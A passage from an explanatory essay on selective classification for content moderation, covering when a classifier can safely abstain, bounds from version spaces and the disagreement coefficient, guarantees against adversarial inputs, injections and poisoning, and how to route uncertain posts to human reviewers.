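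A better proof would not close this gap. Suppose F contains 1,000 rules, each of which bans exactly one of 1,000 code words. An innocent post containing one of these words eliminates only the rule that bans it. Until the banned word appears, every unseen word stays undetermined, although a classifier that allowed them all would be wrong about just one. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar family of rules to show that nobody can improve their bound by more than a constant factor.

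### One threshold on a line

In the example with links, let x be the share of a post's text that consists of links, and suppose reviewers consistently apply a cut-off that the platform doesn't know. If the highest x among the permitted examples is 0.61 and the lowest among the removed ones is 0.63, the cut-off must lie between these values. The undetermined region is the gap between them, and the other examples don't affect it.

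With 99 examples drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected length of the gap is about 0.02. The examples divide the line into 100 pieces with an average length of 0.01, and the gap is expected to be about twice that because the cut-off is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one.

The exact probability that a hundredth post lands in the gap can be found by counting. It lands there if, of all 100 posts, it is the closest to the cut-off on its own side. Two of the 100 posts are the closest on their side, and the hundredth is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the probability is 2 in 100. It is slightly lower if the cut-off is so close to 0 or 1 that one side may have no posts. The same reasoning applies to any continuous distribution, not only the uniform one, so about 2% of new posts are undetermined after 99 examples, and 0.2% after 999.

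A platform can also use the region to choose which posts to label. In Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's 1994 algorithm, the learner requests a label for a new item only if that item is undetermined. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, point out that the learner's version space is always the same as if it had seen every label. With a cut-off near the middle of the line, a platform that started with no labels would send about 18 of its first 10,000 posts to review.

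The platform can rely on so few reviews only if the assumptions hold. If reviewers ban posts for a reason other than links, the platform may keep deciding nearly every post automatically and never send reviewers the posts it gets wrong. Checking a random sample of automatic decisions would expose the problem, although the theory implies that such checks are unnecessary.

### Intervals without a positive example

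Suppose sellers of fake tickets for a concert always ask a price within a certain range, and genuine sellers never do. The platform doesn't know the range, so F contains every possible interval of prices. Reviewers have labelled 99 adverts, all of them genuine.

For any price that appears in none of these adverts, an interval narrow enough to contain that price and none of the 99 others fits the data, and so does a narrow interval somewhere else. The two intervals classify the price differently, so the data leave its label undetermined. This would still be true after a million genuine adverts. The error-free rule therefore sends every advert to review unless its price exactly matches an earlier one.

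Once the examples include a fake advert, the interval must contain its price, so it cannot extend past the nearest genuine price on either side. All prices beyond those two are settled as genuine. After several fakes, the prices between the cheapest and the most expensive fake are settled as fake. The undetermined prices then lie in two gaps, one at each end of the interval, and four adverts mark the edges of these gaps. After m examples, about 4 in every m + 1 new adverts fall into the gaps, by the same counting argument.

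The platform therefore needs examples of violations, which may be rare. If one advert in a hundred is fake, a random sample of 99 contains no fakes 37% of the time.

Straight lines can fail just as badly. Suppose each post has two numerical features, and F contains every classifier that draws a straight line and removes the posts on one side. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the violations on one arc and the innocent posts on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. An unseen post on an arc always sticks out beyond the straight line joining its labelled neighbours. One line that fits the labelled examples can separate the new post from those neighbours, while another keeps them on the same side. Every new post is therefore undetermined, however many examples the platform has.

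This arrangement is a deliberate worst case. If the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, the undetermined share shrinks to zero as examples accumulate. The system can also easily check whether a given post is undetermined without listing the infinitely many lines in the version space. It adds the post to the training data, first labelled as a violation and then as innocent, and tests each time whether a straight line can still separate the two classes. If a line exists both times, the system abstains.

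### What governs the size of the region

Ordinary measures of complexity don't explain why thresholds and intervals behave so differently. The most common one, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals, so both are easy to learn if the classifier is allowed a few mistakes. Theorists have developed other measures for the undetermined region.

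One measure is the size of the version space compression set, the smallest subset of the labelled examples that leaves the version space unchanged. For a threshold, the two posts on either side of the gap are enough. For intervals, when all the labelled adverts are genuine, the set contains one advert for each distinct price, because dropping any of them would let an interval contain that price.

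Wiener and colleagues observe that if a labelled post would be undetermined given all the others, it must belong to the compression set. Applying the counting argument to a random sample of m + 1 posts then gives a general bound:

expected undetermined share after m examples ≤ expected compression set size for m + 1 examples / (m + 1)

For a threshold this is 2/(m + 1). For intervals without a fake advert it is 1, which is no guarantee at all.

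The known bounds become useless when there are many features. For linear classifiers on a mixture of normal distributions, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) cites a bound on the size of the compression set that grows like (ln m)ᵈ⁻¹, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of features. For ten features and a million examples, that expression is about 18 billion, far more than the number of examples. The true compression set may be much smaller, but the theory no longer guarantees that.

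Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how widely the remaining candidates spread their mistakes. Suppose training has shown that every candidate still in the version space differs from the true rule on at most a share r of posts. If they all differ on the same posts, the undetermined share is no more than r. If each differs somewhere else, it can be far larger. The coefficient is the worst such ratio:

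θ(r₀) = the largest value, over all r > r₀, of (undetermined share among all classifiers within r of the true rule) / r

Cut-offs within r of the true one leave a region of r undetermined on each side, 2r in total, so θ is 2 for thresholds. For an interval that contains a share w of all adverts, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. The 1/w arises because a candidate that differs from the truth on slightly more than w of adverts can be a narrow interval anywhere, with no overlap with the true one. If 1% of adverts are fake, θ is 100.

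Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, explain how to bound the undetermined share. With clean labels, every classifier that fits m examples has an error rate of at most about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. The undetermined share is at most that error rate times the disagreement coefficient, θ.

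The bound describes how the region shrinks but greatly overstates its size. After 99 examples, a standard formula limits the error rate of any consistent threshold to 0.20 at 95% confidence. Doubling that limit gives an upper bound of 0.40 on the undetermined share, which is twenty times its actual average. The bound is therefore too loose for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Both measures depend on which posts turn up, but the star number depends only on the family F. It is the size of the largest set of posts for which F contains a starting classifier and, for each post, another classifier that labels that post differently and the rest of the set the same. For thresholds it is 2, because moving the cut-off up or down always changes the nearest post first. For intervals it has no limit, because a narrow interval can contain any one price and exclude all the others, however many there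 are.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves that almost all the earlier measures, including the compression set size and the disagreement coefficient, equal the star number in the worst case. The star number for thresholds is 2, so after m labeled posts the undetermined share averages at most 2/(m + 1) for any distribution of posts.

| True rule | Compression set size | Disagreement coefficient | Expected undetermined share after m examples |
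|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | 2 | about 2/(m + 1) |
| Interval containing a share w of items, after several positive examples | 4 | 4 or 1/w, whichever is larger | about 4/(m + 1) |
| Interval containing no items | m | no limit | 1 |

A high star number means that the family allows many isolated exceptions, and an example of one gives no information about the others. A policy that bans a long list of unrelated code words has this structure, unlike one that bans posts above a threshold on some measurable quantity.

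### When labels are noisy

Reviewers make mistakes, and sometimes they disagree about the same comment. One wrong label is enough to remove the true rule from the version space, and several may leave the version space empty. Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. A selective classifier is pointwise-competitive if, on every item it decides, it gives the same label as f*, the classifier in F with the lowest true error rate. Nobody knows which classifier f* is, but the system can keep every plausible candidate:

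1. Find the classifier in F that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error is at most a fixed margin higher.
3. Decide an item only if all of these classifiers agree on it.

The margin depends on the number of examples, the VC dimension of F and the required confidence. It is large enough that, with high probability, f* is among the classifiers the system keeps. In that case, if all the kept classifiers give an item the same label, f* gives it that label too.

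A system that copies f*, the best cut-off in the family, also copies its mistakes. If f* removes a charity's list of helplines because it contains too many links, the system will remove the list too, and no reviewer will see it.

Noise also makes the undetermined region much larger. Suppose reviewers mislabel one post in ten at random, the cut-off for links is near the middle of the line, and the platform has 10,000 uniformly spread examples. With δ = 0.05, Wiener and El-Yaniv's formula gives a margin of about 21 percentage points. Moving the cut-off by a distance s raises the training error by about 0.8s, because 90% of the examples it passes become mistakes and 10% stop being mistakes. Cut-offs up to 0.26 away on either side therefore stay within the margin, and 52% of new posts are undetermined. With clean labels, the figure would be 0.02%.

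Gelbhart and El-Yaniv derive a tighter margin that accounts for how well the best classifier fits. In the same example it is about 7 points, which leaves 17% of posts undetermined. When f* makes hardly any errors, their margin shrinks roughly like 1/m, while the earlier one shrinks like 1/√m. They also drop a technical assumption about the noise that Wiener and El-Yaniv needed to bound the number of abstentions.

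The system can test whether all the plausible classifiers agree on a post by training one more classifier that is forced to give the post the opposite label. Wiener and El-Yaniv call the resulting increase in training error the disbelief index. If the increase is large, the opposite label fits the data poorly, so the system classifies the post. If it is small, both labels fit the data almost equally well, so the system abstains. Comparing the index with the margin gives exactly the same decisions as checking every classifier in the family.

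Computing the index exactly is infeasible for many families, even linear ones, when the labels are noisy. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated it with support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. They added the test item to the training data with the opposite label and gave it ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They repeated this on 11 random resamples of the data and took the median.

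Tests on six medical data sets, with 100 training examples each, compared the disbelief index with the usual practice of abstaining near the decision boundary. With linear classifiers, the index gave lower error rates at the same coverage on five of the six, with no clear difference on the sixth. On a diabetes data set, abstaining near the boundary never brought the error rate below 8%, while the error rate with the index fell steadily to zero as the system abstained more.

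These are small problems, and the method needs new training for every item. A platform with 100,000 posts a day would have to train over a million classifiers daily. Wiener and El-Yaniv suggest computing the index for a batch of unlabelled items and training a second classifier to reproduce the results. This would be much faster, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Learning that "knows what it knows"

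All the bounds on the undetermined share assume that new posts come from the same source as the training examples. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop this assumption and count abstentions instead. In each round, an opponent may choose any input. The learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", in which case it then observes the answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure. The probability of failure must stay below δ, and the total number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit.

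For a finite family F and clean labels, the learner can again use the version space. It answers when all remaining candidates agree and abstains otherwise. After each abstention, the true answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner abstains at most |F| − 1 times, whatever the opponent does.

Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups of guests will fight. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. If he only memorised the outcome for each group, he might have to say it more than a million times.

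Some simple families of rules remain very hard to learn without making mistakes. Suppose a post breaks a rule only if it has all of certain features, and the learner has to find out which of n features matter. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no violation" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most n + 1 times. Li and colleagues show that if no mistakes are allowed, the number of "don't knows", each of which sends a post to review, can grow like 2ⁿᐟ². For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million reviews.

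For a threshold on a continuous line there is no limit, because an opponent can always choose another point in the remaining gap. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, note that error bounds in this framework can be as large as the set of possible inputs.

Li and colleagues also leave open what to do if the true rule lies outside the family, which is a serious difficulty in applying these ideas to a large learned system. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the general problem, which they called "inductive ambiguity identification", as how to train a system to detect cases whose label the training data leave highly underdetermined and notify people of them.

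A version space solves this problem only relative to a chosen family of rules, and there is no safe way to choose that family. If the family is too narrow, it leaves out the true rule, and the remaining rules may all give a post the same wrong label. If the family contains every possible way of labelling posts, any unseen post can have either label without contradicting the data, so the system must abstain on every unseen post. Any system that decides new posts therefore relies on an assumption about which rules are plausible, and the labelled examples alone cannot confirm that assumption.

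### Neural networks and ensembles

Modern content classifiers are neural networks, which come close to the second extreme. A large network can usually memorise its training data, including wrong labels, and it can just as easily memorise one more post with either label. So for almost any new post, some weights fit all the examples and classify the post as a violation, while other weights fit them equally well and classify it as innocent. The exact version space rule would therefore send nearly everything to review. The disbelief index would also be close to zero nearly everywhere, because forcing the opposite label on one post would hardly raise the training error.

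There is also no known way to search all the weight settings of a large network and prove that those with low training error classify a post the same way. But when the classifiers are straight lines and the labels are clean, the two separability tests provide such a proof.

An ensemble replaces the version space with a small sample from it, say ten networks, and the system abstains when their labels differ. If every network fits the training data, then any post that two of them label differently is undetermined. But the ten may also agree on a post about which thousands of other networks that fit the data equally well would disagree, so their agreement doesn't show that the data determine the label.

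How much this matters depends on how the operator obtains the ten networks. Suppose the undetermined gap for links is 0.02 wide, and the operator draws ten cut-offs from it at random. On average they span nine elevenths of the gap. If the true cut-off is also a random point in the gap, the ensemble wrongly decides about 3 posts in 10,000. That would be a small number of errors to accept for a feasible method.

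Ten classifiers trained on the same data can be identical, because training does not draw them at random. If the method always puts the cut-off halfway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels, all ten will have the same cut-off. They will never disagree, so the system will classify everything between those examples, send none of it to review, and usually get part of it wrong.

In the fake-ticket example, ten networks trained on 99 genuine adverts would probably all learn that every advert is genuine, since that is the simplest pattern in the data. They would agree on every price and let every fake through, whereas the exact rule would send every new price to review. Adding more networks would not help if the same training method biased them all toward the same pattern.

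That preference also makes neural networks useful. If a network could fit anything and had no tendency towards certain patterns, there would be no basis for labelling a new post one way or the other. An operator who uses an ensemble relies on the training method's preferences instead of assuming that the true rule belongs to a known family. The proof that unanimous decisions are correct no longer applies, because the true rule may not match or even resemble any of the ten networks.

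The operator can still use a labelled sample and Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to limit the average error rate of unanimous decisions. But this can't guarantee that the decision on any individual post is correct, and the sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of violation on which all ten networks agree.

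## Guarantees when an adversary chooses the inputs

After 99 evenly spread examples, the gap that contains the cut-off for links covers about 2% of the line, so about 2% of ordinary posts land in it. But an attacker can look for the gap and place every post inside it. The system must then either guess on those posts or abstain and send them all to review.

No algorithm can avoid both reviews and mistakes. Suppose the attacker always posts at the middle of the remaining gap, and the true cut-off is equally likely to lie on either side. The platform must either send each post to review or take a 50% chance of misclassifying it, so 10,000 such posts lead, on average, to at least 5,000 reviews and mistakes combined.

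The argument depends on the attacker being able to halve the gap forever. If the line had only a million values, a gap of 0.02 would contain 20,000 of them. A system that guessed and was corrected after each mistake could locate the cut-off after at most 14 mistakes, but one that never guessed might have to send all 20,000 values to review, because the attacker could work inwards from one edge so that each review settled only one value.

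Theorists have therefore looked for methods that make few mistakes, whatever the inputs, and rarely abstain on ordinary ones. The evidence that such methods exist consists of proofs and one small experiment with handwritten letters.

### Judging a whole batch at once

Much of the earlier work on hostile inputs let the attacker make only small changes to a normal item. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any input. In one example, a spammer gets explicit images past a detector by covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle.

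In this setting, the system first trains a classifier h on n labelled items. Another n ordinary test items are then drawn from the same distribution. An attacker who knows the true rule, the classifier and the algorithm can replace any number of them. The system sees the resulting batch without labels and only then chooses its abstention region. The guarantee limits both the share of the altered batch that the system decides wrongly and the share of the original, unaltered items that fall in the abstention region. In a variant called PQ learning, the training items come from a distribution P and the test items from any other distribution Q, and the guarantee limits rejections on P and errors on Q.

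The system has to see the batch before it decides where to abstain. If it fixed its abstention region in advance, an attacker who found a single confident mistake could fill the batch with copies of it, and the system would get every copy wrong. Waiting rules out instant decisions, but Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could run an offensive-image detector daily, flag the rejected images for inspection and block them afterwards.

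Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h to make as few errors as possible on the labelled examples. Reject nothing yet.
2. Search the family for the classifier c with the highest score. The score is the share of the batch that c and h label differently, leaving out items already rejected, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples that they label differently.
3. If the score is at most ε, stop.
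4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Because the weight is n + 1, one disagreement on a training example lowers c's score by more than the entire batch could raise it. So when the labels are clean, c always comes from the version space. Every round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds.

Rejectron can classify far more inputs without review than the error-free rule can. In the fake-ticket example with 10,000 labelled adverts, all genuine, the error-free rule sends every new price to review. If h labels every advert genuine and ε is 1%, Rejectron rejects only those gaps between neighbouring genuine prices that contain more than 100 of the 10,000 new adverts. If a fraudster puts 3,000 adverts into one gap, they all go to review, along with perhaps one honest advert. If he posts only 80, they all pass as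 genuine, which is within the 1% limit.

Errors stay below ε because the true rule is itself a candidate for c and agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the items not yet rejected, the true rule would score above ε and the search would continue. Rejectron rejects few ordinary items because it never rejects a training example. If a region is built from so few classifiers and contains none of the n training examples, it probably contains few other items from the same distribution.

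With a suitable ε, both quantities are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

where d is the VC dimension of the family. For price intervals, d is 2. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.6% for 10,000 training and 10,000 test adverts, and getting it below 1% takes nearly a million of each. When training and test items come from the same distribution, the usual error bound shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some families if the test items may be arbitrary.

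The error limit is a percentage of the whole batch, whereas selective risk is measured only over the items the system decides. If the limit is 0.9% and the system rejects 95% of a heavily attacked batch, up to 18% of its decisions on the rest could be wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that the rule stays the same between training and testing, so it would not hold if the policy changed. Noise weakens it considerably. If even the best classifier in the family errs on 1% of items, no method can in general keep errors and rejections below roughly 10%, the square root of 1%.

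Step 2 requires a procedure that, for any labelled data set, can find the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors. The system runs this procedure on an artificial data set containing n + 1 copies of each training example, with the label h gives it, and one copy of each remaining test item, with the opposite label. This resembles the disbelief index, except that it forces the opposite label on a whole batch instead of one post. A proof can assume such a procedure, but for many families of classifiers nobody knows a fast one.

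In the experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters. They then either filled the test batch with repeated copies of letters it got wrong or mixed in capitals. They used a related algorithm, URejectron, which chooses what to reject without using labels. Its simplest version achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the repeated letters or the capitals. The experiment did not test anything similar to disguised spam.

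### Faster algorithms for well-behaved data

Even for linear classifiers, the time needed for PQ learning is believed to grow exponentially with the square root of the number of features if the training inputs can follow any distribution. To address this problem, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, assume that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution.

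For linear classifiers, the difficult case again resembles the fake tickets. The boundary may lie so far from most of the data that all the training examples have the same label and give almost no information about the boundary's direction. An attacker could then place test items far out on the other side. The 2024 algorithm removes such outliers from the test data. It searches for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on the test items than on ordinary ones, and rejects the items with the most extreme values. For example, if one ordinary post in 10,000 has more than 50 links but one test post in 20 does, nearly all the test posts with that many links are outliers. The algorithm can reject them all while rejecting few posts from honest users. It repeats the search until no such polynomial remains.

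With clean labels, the running time for linear classifiers grows like the number of features raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). With noisy labels, that power grows roughly like 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The result shows that PQ learning doesn't always take exponential time, but the version for noisy labels is too slow to run on a platform's traffic. An operator would also have to show that its posts follow one of the assumed distributions.

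"Tolerant" in the title refers to a different kind of learner, which may refuse a whole batch if it detects that the distribution has changed. Earlier such algorithms could refuse a batch because of a tiny change. If refusal meant human review, a few odd posts could send the imaginary platform's entire daily intake of 100,000 to its reviewers. The new algorithms accept batches as long as the change is below a limit proportional to ε, though a larger attack could still trigger a refusal.

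### Hostile posts in a stream

Most platforms classify posts one by one as they arrive. Goel and colleagues (2023) propose a setting between random and fully hostile inputs. In each round, an attacker either injects an item or lets an ordinary one be drawn at random. The system labels the item or abstains, then receives the true label but no indication of whether the attacker injected the item.

The labels are always correct, even for injected items, which is why researchers call these clean-label injections. They can still do harm, because the system learns from past items that the attacker chose. The total error has two parts:

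- mistakes, which count on every round
- abstentions, which count only on rounds when the attacker injected nothing.

A classifier that learns a threshold on a line makes no mistakes if it abstains whenever an input falls in the gap where past labels don't determine the answer. The expected number of counted abstentions over T rounds is at most 2 log T, or about 23 for 100,000 posts. The attacker can't raise this limit, because each correctly labelled injection either narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged.

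For intervals, this strategy could abstain forever. The 2023 paper's main algorithm therefore risks a prediction when a mistake would be informative. It assumes the system knows the distribution of ordinary items, and it uses ρₖ, the probability that the version space can label k randomly drawn ordinary items in every possible way. When a post arrives, the algorithm computes what ρₖ would be under each of the two labels. If both values are above 60% of the current ρₖ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves ρₖ larger, so a wrong prediction shrinks ρₖ by at least 40%. Once ρₖ is small enough, the algorithm moves on to k − 1.

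In the fake-ticket example, it starts calling adverts genuine before it has seen a fake. It gets the first fake wrong, but that mistake rules out every interval that doesn't contain the fake's price.

Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by d² log T and the expected number of counted abstentions by 6d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, replace the separate stages with a single quantity, the sum of βᵏρₖ over all k from 0 to d. Their algorithm abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of it, so each mistake removes at least a quarter. The sum starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

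d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

With β = T, they expect at most two counted abstentions. The new bound is better only when d is at least 4:

| Family, with T = 100,000 | Mistakes, 2023 bound | Mistakes, 2026 bound | Counted abstentions, 2023 | Counted abstentions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price intervals (d = 2) | 46 | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| Linear classifiers with ten features (d = 11) | 1,393 | 440 | 66 | 2 |

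An operator rarely knows the distribution of ordinary posts, and an attacker can spoil attempts to estimate it from past traffic. A natural way to estimate the share of posts whose labels are undetermined is to remove each past post in turn and check whether the others determine its label. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject many copies of one post. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the estimate falls towards zero even though the copies add no information about ordinary posts.

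The guarantees are much weaker when the distribution is unknown. The 2023 paper covered only families of VC dimension 1 and axis-aligned rectangles, which generalise intervals to several features. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended the guarantees to every family with a finite VC dimension, but mistakes and counted abstentions each grow roughly like T³ᐟ⁴. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to the order of √(dT) and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. An operator can trade mistakes for counted abstentions but can't make both grow only logarithmically.

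These general results assume that the attacker fixes his injections in advance. An attacker who watches which of his posts go to review and adjusts the next ones has more power. Both 2026 papers have guarantees against such an attacker only for classifier families with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

These results on injected posts all require clean labels. Heinzler's 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and then allows for labels that are wrong at random. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, since a removed post with a link share of 0.62 no longer proves that the cut-off is below 0.62 if its label may be wrong. Heinzler derives limits on mistakes and counted abstentions for thresholds on a line, but extending them to richer families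 remains an open problem.

The feedback in these models also differs from a moderation platform's. The system usually receives the true label after every post, although in a variant called censored feedback it receives the label only if it made a prediction. On a platform, reviewers commonly label the posts on which the system abstains, while most automatic decisions go unchecked. The threshold method can still work there because it needs labels only for posts in the gap, but an algorithm that learns from its mistakes can't learn from those nobody notices. The model better fits the example that Blanchard and colleagues use to motivate it, in which a computer guesses which branch of a program to run next and always finds out whether it was right.

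### When the attacker can alter the training data

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can alter both the items and the labels in the training data. For each new input, a robustly reliable learner outputs a label and a number η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule is in the family of rules the learner considers and the attacker has altered at most a share η of the training examples. This holds even if the attacker knew the new input in advance and aimed every change at it. An operator who wants protection against 1% corruption can have the system abstain whenever η is below 0.01.

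This guarantee is stronger than stability, which means only that the attacker couldn't have changed the answer. For example, a classifier that calls every post harmless is perfectly stable but wrong about every harmful post.

The method resembles the treatment of noisy labels, except that the attacker's budget sets the margin of error. If the attacker has altered at most 1% of the examples, the true rule misclassifies at most 1% of the altered set, so the system keeps every classifier whose error rate on that set is 1% or less. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can decide more inputs.

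Suppose the line has 1,000 uniformly spread examples, and the attacker may alter ten of them. If he alters none, the system keeps the cut-offs within about 0.01 of the true one and abstains on about 2% of ordinary posts. If he relabels the ten examples just above the true cut-off as permitted, the system also keeps cut-offs up to about 0.02 above it. A post 0.015 above the true cut-off, which the system would otherwise have removed automatically, then goes to review.

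The guarantee therefore prevents this attacker from causing a wrong decision but still lets him force a deferral. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause low-confidence predictions "in a targeted way". They do limit this attack, so in this example he cannot force a deferral on posts more than about 0.02 from the cut-off.

### Who pays for an abstention

A human review takes time whether an honest user or an attacker wrote the post. The guarantees mostly count only the reviews of ordinary posts:

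| Work | Abstentions the guarantee limits | Limit on abstentions caused by hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Those on ordinary items | The share of the batch that the attacker replaces |
| Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, PQ version | Those on ordinary items | The distance between the two distributions |
| Goel and colleagues, and later work on injections | Those on rounds without an injection | None |
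| Balcan and colleagues | Those on ordinary items, after limited poisoning | None if the attacker also chooses the new inputs |

For the batch setting, Goldwasser and colleagues limit how much review load an attacker can add. They show that the rejected share of the altered batch is at most the rejected share of the original items plus the share that the attacker replaced. An attacker who replaces 5% of 100,000 posts can therefore add at most 5,000 reviews. But this limit equals the number of posts replaced, so it offers a platform no more protection than assuming that every hostile post goes to review.

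The work on injections sets no limit. Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove that their bounds can't be improved. They construct a stream from L blocks that look alike, only one of which contains ordinary traffic. The system can't tell which one, so on average only one in L of its abstentions falls in that block and counts. With 100 blocks, a system with ten counted abstentions would have abstained about 1,000 times.

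The omission is deliberate. Yu and Blanchard argue that abstaining on hostile items without penalty is essentially necessary when those items may make up a large part of the stream, and the example of the attacker who keeps halving the gap shows why. Other models, such as Chow's rule and Li and colleagues' "I don't know" framework, penalize every abstention. Blanchard and colleagues also cite work by Kalai and Kanade that gives each abstention a fixed penalty in the batch setting.

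Treating abstention as free is more realistic if no person has to review the input. Yu and Blanchard suggest that in content moderation an abstention might trigger a conservative default policy, and they mention human review for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A platform that automatically withheld uncertain posts would lose little by withholding an attacker's. It would harm honest users whose posts fell in the same region and were withheld too, but the guarantees limit how many users this affects.

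The imaginary platform, however, sends uncertain posts to reviewers who can handle 2,000 a day and already receive 1,500. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 different posts in the undetermined gap. By the 2023 paper's measure, the system performs perfectly on them, because it makes no mistakes and its abstentions aren't counted. But the reviewers now have 6,500 posts to read and can't get to 4,500 of them. If the platform leaves the unread posts up or lets the classifier decide them, the proof no longer covers what happens to them, because it relies on abstentions being safe.

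## Choosing reviewers and managing the review queue

Reviewers who can read only 2,000 of 6,500 waiting posts need a rule for choosing which ones. Picking the posts the classifier is least sure about ignores whether a person would do any better on them and how long the posts would wait for review. Researchers who study learning to defer estimate how well a person would do on each post, and a smaller group also account for the wait in the queue.

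### Comparing the classifier with the reviewer

Learning to defer means training the rule that hands over cases with regard to how well the person will do on them. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a post x, m(x) the reviewer's label and y the correct one. As before, g(x) is 1 if the classifier decides the post and 0 if it abstains. The system loss is

E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + (1 − g(x)) · 1{m(x) ≠ y} ]

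where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of all posts that end with a wrong decision, whoever made it. Selective risk counts only the classifier's mistakes, so a platform can improve it by passing hard posts to reviewers who get them wrong too. The system loss would show no improvement.

The expected loss on a post is the probability that whoever decides it, the classifier or the reviewer, makes an error. As long as one post's route doesn't affect any other post, the best rule is to send each post to whichever of the two is less likely to be wrong.

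Suppose a reviewer has time for one of these two posts:

| Post | Classifier's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| A joke in a dialect the reviewer doesn't speak | 45% | 48% |
| A threat that only makes sense after reading earlier messages | 15% | 2% |

The classifier is far less certain about the joke, but the threat should go to the reviewer. On 1,000 such pairs, the classifier alone would make about 600 mistakes. Sending the threats to review would reduce that to 470, while sending the jokes would increase it to 630. When some mistakes are more harmful than others, the platform compares expected harm, as in the rule for setting the review band, but uses the reviewer's error rate on this kind of post instead of an average.

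Reviewers' error rates are hard to estimate on a moderation platform. The platform needs to compare reviewers' decisions with more reliable judgments of the same posts, but usually the reviewer's decision is the only one recorded. A system trained on such records would treat every reviewer decision as correct. To measure the error rate, the platform has to send some already reviewed posts to a panel or a specialist.

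### Training the two parts together or separately

The number of mistakes changes in jumps, so small adjustments to a network's weights usually leave it the same and don't show how to reduce it. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it also minimises the system loss.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes several attempts to find a suitable loss function for learning to defer. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag later showed that the loss used in that work was inconsistent and supplied a consistent one, but Verma and Nalisnick found that the new loss gave miscalibrated estimates of how often the person is right.

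Joint training fits the classifier and the deferral rule at the same time. It doesn't penalise the classifier for mistakes on posts that go to a person, so the classifier can specialise in the rest. *Sample efficient learning of predictors that complement humans* recommends joint training so that the model makes up for people's weaknesses. In two-stage training, the operator first trains a classifier on all posts and then trains a deferral rule for it.

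A small classifier might handle 900 posts with links and 100 possible threats. With joint training, it gets 95% of the link posts right but only 50% of the possible threats, because it has learned to leave those to people. With separate training, it gets 92% and 85% right. If reviewers decide all the possible threats and misjudge five, the jointly trained system makes 50 mistakes and the separately trained one makes 77. On a night when no reviewers are working, the jointly trained system makes 95 mistakes, including 50 on possible threats, and the other makes 87.

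Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reject joint training because a jointly trained classifier is weakest on the cases it will have to decide when reviewers are unavailable. Their argument is convincing for moderation, where staffing varies by the hour.

The benefit of joint training also depends on the classifier having limited capacity or data. Verma and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier gives every post its most probable label, whether or not a person will decide on that post. A network with enough capacity and data could learn about links without getting worse at threats, so it would not need to specialise.

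### Several reviewers with limited hours

When there are several reviewers and no workload limits, the best rule assigns each post to the reviewer or classifier most likely to be right about it. If one reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier and the other reviewers on every post, she gets them all.

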